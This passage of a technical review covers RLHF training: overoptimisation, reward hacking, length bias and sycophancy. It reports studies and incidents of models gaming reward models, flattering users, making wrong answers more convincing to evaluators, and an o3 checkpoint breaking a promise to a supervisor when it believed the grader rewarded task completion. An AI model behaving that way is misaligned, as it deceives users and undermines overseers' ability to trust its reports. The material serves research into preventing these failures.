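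Moving probability to unseen responses is not always harmful. Song and colleagues describe a case with three equally likely responses whose features lie along a line, with the second halfway between the others. If judges prefer the second to the first, training lowers the first response's score and raises the third's. When each of those scores changes by 1, the probabilities go from a third each to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The preferred response becomes less likely, while the probability of the third, which nobody judged, doubles. This is the right outcome if quality keeps improving along the line. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, and this kind of extrapolation is one reason it can still improve a model.

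### Is checking easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations and found most support for a gap between generation and verification. For many tasks, recognising a good response is simpler than producing one, so learning a reward model takes fewer comparisons than learning a policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, a much smaller set than all possible policies. DPO has to search the larger set using the same comparisons.

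This fits Dong and colleagues' conjecture that reward models generalise better than policies. It also explains why fresh responses can help even though they contain no new information about what people want. They let the policy learn what the reward model already implies, much as someone who knows the rules of chess still learns from playing. If the explanation is right, PPO's advantage should shrink on tasks where judging a response is as hard as writing it.

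The two explanations are compatible. HyPO's results support the view that controlling the divergence matters, but PPO still leads, possibly because the reward model contributes something that stored pairs do not.

### GRPO on stored pairs

*Humanline* provides the strongest evidence that fresh responses aren't needed. It runs GRPO directly on a preference dataset by treating each stored pair as a group of two. Since the advantages in such a group are always 1 and −1, GRPO needs neither a reward model nor any new text. However, because other models wrote the responses, the probability ratios no longer correct for the difference between the current policy and the one that generated the text.

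Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on stored pairs and compared it with versions trained on fresh responses to the same prompts. The same reward model labelled both sets. For GRPO, DPO and a related method called KTO, training on fresh responses gave win rates on AlpacaEval 2 that were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on stored pairs.

With two changes, GRPO on stored pairs matched GRPO on fresh responses and trained more than six times as fast. The first change regularly replaces the reference policy with the policy from the previous step, so that the ratios measure recent changes in the policy. The second limits each token's ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before it enters the loss. Replacing the reference policy accounted for most of the gain, but neither change was enough alone.

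Liu and colleagues explain this with prospect theory, a model of how people misjudge probabilities. They argue that good training data should match what people think the policy is likely to produce, and that clipping imitates a human bias. They concede that a theory developed for gambles with money may not carry over to text, but the experimental result does not depend on the theory.

That result is a limited test of RLHF. The fresh-response version of GRPO also used groups of two, although GRPO benefits from larger groups. A reward model supplied all the labels, so the labels on the stored pairs were probably more consistent than human labels. Because the reference policy moves, it no longer keeps the trained policy close to the starting model, which matters if the labels contain errors that the policy can exploit.

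The method also depended on which stored responses it used. When Liu and colleagues trained on the quarter of the data that was least likely under the starting model, results were significantly worse. This suggests that a developer can do without fresh responses and still get the necessary coverage by carefully choosing stored ones that resemble what the policy would write.

### Going back to the judges

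Generating new text cannot correct the reward model. In the example with A, B and C, a policy that learns to write C will keep getting high scores for it, however much text it generates. Iterated RLHF corrects the reward model by asking people to judge what the policy now writes.

Suppose judges compare 1,000 pairs of responses from the policy trained at β = 0.1. About 90 of the pairs contain both A and C, and A should win about 65 of those. Together with the three original comparisons, these results put C's estimated reward 0.93 below A's, close to the true gap of 1, so one round is enough to correct the ranking. The new comparisons are especially useful because the policy had moved to C, where the reward model was wrong.

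At β = 0.02, however, the same round would achieve nothing. The policy would give A about four times in 100 trillion, so every pair would contain two examples of C, and the judges would never compare C with A. Drawing one response in each pair from the reference policy would fix this, since about half the pairs would then contain A and C.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that this waste can last a very long time. It studies the version of Mei and colleagues' method that collects new comparisons. This version reverses the sign of the extra term so that the policy tries uncertain responses. In one problem with three responses, the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying 0.5 or more below the optimum for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest possible reward. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.02, that is over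 10^21 rounds. The policy keeps comparing two poor responses and never samples the good one during those rounds.

Always comparing with the reference policy can fail too. If the reference policy is poor, the new response wins almost every time, and the judges' choices provide little information about which new responses are best. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. When β is small, the average shortfall then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, without the exponential delay. Their analysis covers a single prompt with a separate score for each response, so a language model that generalises between prompts may behave differently.

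The most direct evidence for iterated RLHF with human comparisons is still Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 result on Reddit summaries. Dong and colleagues report gains from repeated rounds at a larger scale, but their comparisons came from a reward model instead of people. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO for three rounds, using 20,000 new prompts in each. For every prompt, the policy generated several responses, and those the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair.

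| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | MT-Bench | Chat-Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| One pass of DPO on stored pairs | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Three rounds of DPO on new pairs | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |

All three are tests of conversation, and higher scores are better. Results on academic tests barely changed between one pass and three rounds. Grade-school maths rose from 79.8% to 80.7%, and TruthfulQA fell from 61.8% to 60.4%.

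Because the reward model stayed frozen, this is offline RLHF in the sense used here, and the table measures the value of fresh generation but not what new human judgements would have added. Collecting those judgements would have been expensive. Finding the best and worst of eight responses takes at least ten comparisons, so labelling all 60,000 prompts this way would have required about 600,000 human judgements, collected in three batches with training paused each time.

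Open recipes from 2025 and 2026 make similar choices. In both *Nemotron-Cascade* and the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the policy generates new responses throughout training and a reward model scores them.

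## Why can quality fall while the reward model's score rises?

Fine-tuning trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, but some of those scores are wrong. Overoptimisation happens when the policy's score keeps rising while the true quality of its responses falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it.

To trace the fall, researchers need to measure the policy's true quality at many points in training, and paying people to judge it each time is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of people.

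### A gold model and its proxies

The "gold" model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores served as the measure of true quality. The starting policy generated pairs of responses to InstructGPT's prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation. They used either PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses.

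With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. This rise and fall appears in averages over many prompts, but single prompts don't follow a smooth curve.

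### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had gone by d, the square root of KL(π‖π_init), where π_init is the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

PPO: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

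The constants a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). For PPO, a − b·log d − b = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a height of b × e^(a/b − 1).

The table uses made-up constants: a = 0.6 and b = 0.15 for best-of-n, and a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 for PPO.

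| KL(π‖π_init), nats | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.60 (peak) | 0.46 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 55 | 7.4 | | 0.74 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | | 0.70 |
| 403 | 20.1 | | 0 |

Best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the peak's divergence, and PPO at e², or about 7.4, times.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula can't be right near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but the alternatives they tried fit worse.

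PPO needs far more divergence from the starting policy than best-of-n does, both to improve the policy and to make it worse. Best-of-n only picks among the starting policy's own responses, whereas each PPO step changes the policy produced by the previous step, so equal divergence doesn't mean the two methods have optimised equally. They look much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although PPO reaches a higher peak gold score.

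### Larger reward models, more data, larger policies

Larger proxies gave better results. For PPO, one value of a fitted every size of proxy, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak depends exponentially on b, so small changes in b shift it a lot. In the made-up example, lowering b from 0.10 to 0.08 moves the peak from 55 nats to 245 and raises its height from 0.74 to 1.25.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the average loss on held-out pairs was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same data lowered it only to 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

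Policy size made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, even though a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, both GPT-3 models, and caution that the curves may break down for models capable of actively manipulating a reward model.

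Using a gold model also made the problem simpler than it is in practice, because its labels contained no random errors and the experiment left out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want.

### Noise alone cannot make quality fall

Selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a proxy score is the true score plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of zero. Among responses with a proxy score of p, the average true score is

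p × Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, responses with a proxy score of 4 have an average true score of 2. Half of the apparent gain is luck, but the true score still rises with the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike those in the comparisons. A pattern that holds in the data, such as longer answers being better, may fail once the policy takes it further than any response the judges saw.

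For example, suppose the starting policy gives a dull response 89.9% of the time, a good one 10% of the time and a bad one 0.1% of the time. Their true scores are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model gets the first two right but, as with the rare response C in the previous section, overrates the third and gives it a score of 2. The formula for the optimal policy then gives:

| β | Dull | Good | Bad but overrated | Reward model's average | True average | Divergence, nats |
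|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 1/2 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 1/3 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 1.35 |
| 1/4 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 1.22 | 0.27 | 2.66 |
| 1/5 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 1.56 | −0.19 | 4.17 |
| 1/10 | under 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −0.99 | 6.86 |

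Quality improves at first because the good response starts out 100 times as common as the overrated one. But every time 1/β goes up by 1, the ratio of overrated to good responses grows by a factor of e, so the overrated response eventually outnumbers the good one. The reward model's average score rises all the way down the table, so it doesn't show when quality starts to fall.

### Does the KL penalty protect quality?

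In the table, a β of about 1/3 would stop the policy close to its highest true average. The penalty can also work this way in practice, but the developer has to choose β without seeing the true average.

When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a stronger penalty had the same effect on that score as stopping training earlier. A stronger penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but not the gold score. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

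A weak penalty also wasn't enough in later experiments. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with open models and deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons. With a single reward model, they needed a β of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation under PPO, and the policy ended up significantly worse than it could have been. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a policy using Dr. GRPO with a β of 0.01. Its gold score still peaked at a KL divergence of around 100 nats and then declined.

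### When a small divergence buys a huge reward

A limit on divergence protects quality only if extreme errors in the reward model's scores are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose that, purely because of the reward model's errors, the starting policy's responses score above t with probability 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A new policy could produce them 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. These responses score 1,500 on average, so they add about 15 to the average reward, while the new policy's divergence from the starting policy is only 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces scores above a million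 once in 100,000 responses gains the same 15 with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. In both cases the true quality is almost unchanged.

In general, raising the probability of scores above t to c/t adds at least about c to the average reward, at a divergence of roughly

(c/t) × log(1 / P(score > t))

If the scores have heavy tails, the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows, so a policy can reach any reward with almost no divergence. If the scores are normally distributed, the logarithm is about t²/2, so the divergence is about ct/2 and grows with t.

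Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could still improve true quality. A developer can also rule out the problem by capping the reward.

One test for heavy tails in real reward models used two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. In a separate search for token sequences with unusually high scores, the best one found was extremely unlikely under the Llama model. Training the Llama model to produce it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the original and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so it doesn't rule out heavy tails.

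Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain Gao and colleagues' curves. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, lowering β raises quality indefinitely. Since quality fell in the experiments, they suspect that the errors were not independent of quality. The same is true of the dull, good and overrated responses, where scores all lie between 0 and 2, so heavy tails are impossible, but the response with the largest error is also the worst.

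### Direct preference methods follow the same curve

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results also get worse with too much optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied this in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts. It compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, which use the same preference data but different loss functions, and tried seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

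For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence increased. With a weak constraint on divergence, most runs of the largest model did best within the first quarter of a single pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, but the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. Their best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the PPO formula, so the data don't show which of the two is right.

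Quality may fall for a different reason in DPO than in PPO, since DPO's loss does not control the probability of responses outside the data, as Xu and colleagues showed. Developers also can't rely on the loss to decide when to stop training. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the loss nor the accuracy of the policy's implied rewards was strongly related to the quality of its summaries.

### DeepSeek-R1 stopped after 400 steps

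*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek dealt with overoptimisation by keeping learned reward models out of reasoning tasks. The company had found that these models were easy to exploit in large-scale training and that retraining them took a lot of resources. For general requests, it trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 comparisons judged by another model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the two responses in random order, and DeepSeek averaged the scores and kept only pairs with a clear difference. DeepSeek also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar across the dataset. The helpfulness model scored only R1's final answer, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning.

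The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It classified each response individually, based on both R1's reasoning and its answer.

DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The paper explains that more steps with them "may lead to reward hacking", or exploiting flaws in a reward. As evidence, it charts a run in which the helpfulness reward rose while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse.

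That chart shows that training on the helpfulness reward can damage another ability. It doesn't show that people would have found the responses less helpful, and the decline might resemble InstructGPT's losses on standard tests after PPO. Either way, the KL penalty probably gave little protection, because the final stage kept most settings from an earlier one, in which β was only 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy every 400 steps. Limiting the number of steps was a form of early stopping.

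### Asking again, or asking several reward models

Collecting new comparisons during training should delay the fall. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for k rounds of PPO, with a new reward model in each. If each round covers a distance of d/k and follows the same curve, the total gold score is

k × (d/k) × (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The gain over a single round is b × d × log k. In the made-up PPO example, splitting the distance to the peak into four rounds would raise the gold score from 0.74 to 1.76. This result is calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

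Coste and colleagues trained an ensemble of five reward models on the same existing comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose four of the five models give one response a score of about 1 and the fifth gives it 3, while all five give another response 1.3. The first response has the higher average, about 1.4, but the second ranks higher if we use the lowest of the five scores, or the average minus half the variance. These two rules are practical versions of pessimism that use disagreement between the models in place of a standard error.

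With best-of-n, both cautious rules prevented overoptimisation up to n = 12,500, even with 25% of the labels wrong. With PPO, they reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 then prevented it without notable loss of quality, whereas a single reward model needed a β 20 times as large.

An ensemble of reward models can't detect an error that all its members share, and models trained on the same comparisons from the same base model are likely to share many. Ono and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies continued to exploit such errors.

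### Which updates might point the wrong way?

Ono and colleagues' own method, SignCert-PO, needs only one reward model. It starts from the observation that an error does most harm when it changes the sign of an advantage, because training then makes a bad response more likely. A reward model usually ends with a weighted sum of features, so the method calculates how much those weights would have to change to reverse the sign:

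safety margin = |advantage| / distance of the response's features from the group's average features

It then multiplies each advantage by 1 − (tolerance / safety margin). Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 0.5, and their features are at distances of 1 and 5 from the average, so their safety margins are 0.5 and 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.2, the first response keeps 60% of its advantage. The second response's advantage becomes −0.5, so training makes that response less likely even though it scored above average.

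The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a gold model preferred each policy's response over a reference response. The ensemble combines three reward models using Coste and colleagues' variance method.

| Task and policy | Before fine-tuning | Dr. GRPO | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
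| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

On instruction following, ordinary Dr. GRPO left both policies worse than before fine-tuning, and SignCert-PO avoided this. On summarization, SignCert-PO helped the weakest model a lot and the Qwen models little or not at all. Its benefit was greatest when preference data were scarce.

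The ensemble did surprisingly badly. Ono and colleagues built it from smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, which is a harder test than Coste and colleagues' ensemble of five full copies. But larger reward models didn't help on summaries with Pythia 1B.

SignCert-PO still needs the KL penalty. With its weight β at 0.001, the gold score collapsed just as it did under Dr. GRPO. Ono and colleagues used the gold model's scores to choose every method's settings. The comparison between methods is fair, but a developer without a gold model might not find such good settings.

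### Updating the reward model without new judgements

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model during training without collecting new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations. After each policy update, it pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group as a new comparison and retrains the last part of the reward model on these comparisons.

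The reward model is then trained on its own judgments. If it overrates a response, that response becomes the "preferred" one in the new comparison, so training can reinforce the mistake. Huang and colleagues' results suggest this is a real risk. When they retrained only the final layer, without the policy's activations, GRPO's win rate on Reddit summaries fell from 75.2% to 67.0%. With the full method, it rose to 81.0%. The full method also raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2 from 29.5% to 35.6%.

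These are substantial gains, and the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. But better final results don't establish that R2M prevents overoptimisation. Testing that would require tracking true quality as training continues, to see whether its peak comes later or disappears.

### Uncertainty estimates still need a training test

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict a range of plausible scores. Their version of GRPO then gives less weight to responses with a wide range. They show why this is needed with a request for a "brief and practical tip". A wordy, heavily formatted answer mistakenly gets a score of 20, which raises the group's average to 9. A good answer with a score of 8 is below that average, so its advantage is negative and GRPO makes it less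 likely.

Pan and colleagues report in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they don't train a policy in their experiments. They test how well the reward model predicts existing ratings on the half of the responses it is most certain about. On three datasets, it explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variation in those ratings, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best alternatives. They leave broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work.

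The method also learns from numerical ratings, which ordinary comparisons don't provide. It sets the width of its ranges using held-out examples that resemble the training data. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable if the policy moves far from those examples, which is when overoptimisation is most likely.

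## What is learned from mistaken human judgements?

A reward model may generalize poorly from its training comparisons, for example by overrating a kind of response that judges rarely saw. It may also learn the judges' own mistakes when they chose the worse response. Larger reward models and ensembles can reduce errors of generalization, but they can't correct the judges' mistakes, because a reward model that predicts judgements more accurately also predicts the mistaken ones more accurately.

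When β is small, optimising against the reward model can turn a modest majority among the judges into near-uniform behaviour. Suppose a user states a common misconception, one reply corrects it, another agrees with it, and judges prefer the agreeable reply 60% of the time. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model scores the agreeable reply ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. If the reference policy agrees with the user 10% of the time, the optimal policy does so 14% of the time at β = 1, 86% at β = 0.1, and practically always at InstructGPT's β of 0.02.

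The remedies for scarce data don't help here. With 1,000 comparisons of the two replies, the standard error of the estimated reward gap is only 0.06, so a pessimistic method would keep the same ranking. Iterated RLHF would collect more comparisons from the same judges and get the same result. Measuring the reward model's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, because no model could match more than 60% of these choices.

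### Longer answers

Judges often prefer the longer of two answers. This isn't always a mistake, because a longer answer may contain more information. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement came from length alone. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and artificial comparisons of dialogue replies (RLCD). In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, and was prompted to make one of them worse.

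They sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bin. The average gain within bins is the part that greater length doesn't explain. They also trained policies with a reward that depended only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
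| Average length after PPO, tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the supervised model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the supervised model, length reward only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is rough, because few responses from before PPO were similar in length to those from after it. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%.

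Language models judged the responses in place of humans, and they may favour long answers too. But length can't fully explain the win rates. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the supervised model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while the policy trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to lengthen them with description.

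Length bias starts as a slight preference for longer responses in the labels, which the reward models greatly exaggerate. A rule that always picked the longer response would match 56% of the choices in WebGPT, 60% in Stack Exchange and 63% in RLCD. But among responses to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and in most of the pairs they learned easily, the longer response had won.

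One remedy is to drop pairs from the data until longer and shorter responses win equally often. On Stack Exchange, this removed the correlation with length and lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 62%. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and it still beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance. On RLCD, most of the correlation remained and the policy got worse.

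Newer reward models still have this bias to some degree. For example, the smallest reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) led its policy to write longer answers. GRPO's division by response length can add a separate bias, whatever the judges prefer.

### Answers that agree with the user

A sycophantic language model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this behaviour consistently in five AI assistants across four writing tasks. To find a cause, they analysed existing preference data and found that judges were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic response over a correct one, and optimising responses against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful.

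This evidence makes the labels a likely cause, but not the only one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to the released version. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained checkpoint did. Supervised fine-tuning comes before preference training and uses no comparisons, so some of this behaviour probably comes from the example responses, which could teach it by showing the assistant apologising and changing its answer.

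Yao and colleagues also measured how certain each model was of its original answer. When the user objected and named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up answers they were more certain of as often as those they were less certain of. Sycophancy thus persists in models tested in 2026, at least in open ones.

The extent of sycophancy depends on how it is defined. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main ways of measuring it and found that existing research did not evaluate how people perceive it. This omission matters more for praise and reassurance, which may seem kind to one reader and flattering to another, than for abandoned correct answers, which are errors whatever the user thinks of them.

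### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy,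 and that user ratings probably added to the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable responses.

A made-up example shows how individually harmless changes can add up this way. Suppose a frank reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 1.5 points lower on user ratings. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the frank reply leads by 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25. If a change moves 0.08 of the weight to user ratings, the frank reply still leads. Two such changes reduce the primary signal's weight to 0.54, and the flattering reply leads by 0.15.

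OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the signals one at a time. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had more generally blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It can be hard to call such ratings mistaken, because someone who gives a thumbs-up may be honestly reporting that they enjoyed a reply, even if it leads them into a bad decision a week later.

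The pre-release tests missed the new model's sycophancy partly because they used similar evidence. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of users and measured their ratings, usage and preferences in side-by-side comparisons. These users seemed to like it. The automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

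Unlike in offline RLHF, the ratings in this case came from a live product and the reward had many parts. But the same thing could easily happen with a fixed dataset if the people who test the finished model share the labellers' preferences.

### Wrong answers that look right

Agreeing with judges is only one way for a policy to win them over. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied evaluators who had limited time to check answers to questions and computer programs, and found that training made wrong answers more convincing to them. This can happen without any intention to deceive. If the policy can't solve a problem and judges can't check the solution in time, the easiest way left to earn more reward is to make the wrong answer look better.

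The researchers also trained policies with a perfectly accurate reward. An answer to a question earned a reward only if it was correct, and a program only if it passed every test. Correctness increased, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly in some cases and fell in others. On the question-answering task, the accurate reward did not reward better explanations. The policy's explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators tended to mark themselves as unsure.

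The comparison suggests that the policy learned to persuade because of the flawed reward, not because of reinforcement learning in general. It also shows that a policy can improve without a rise in human approval. Judges choosing between the two kinds of policy by approval alone might have picked the less accurate one.

The experiment provides little evidence of how large the effect would be in a model from 2026. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on the same questions, but its remaining mistakes may come with more convincing arguments, and people increasingly give such models work that is hard to check.

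### Does training teach a model to please its grader?

A policy can flatter users out of habit, without representing who or what scores its responses. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a different possibility, called reward-seeking, in which a model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves exactly like a well-meaning one. Telling them apart requires changing the model's beliefs about the grader.

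Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by training two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If both copies follow the grader, their code will differ in the direction of the grader's preference:

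grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it

They applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

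Another experiment tested whether the model would stay honest when that meant failing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
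| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The 87% rate is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it more dishonest. It became more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents described the company's leaders as wanting the task finished.

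These results concern tasks with automatic grading. The invented grader scored code, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking. Their definition of a grader includes a preference reward model, but they limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. They suggest, but did not test, that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most aware of what earns reward in conversation.

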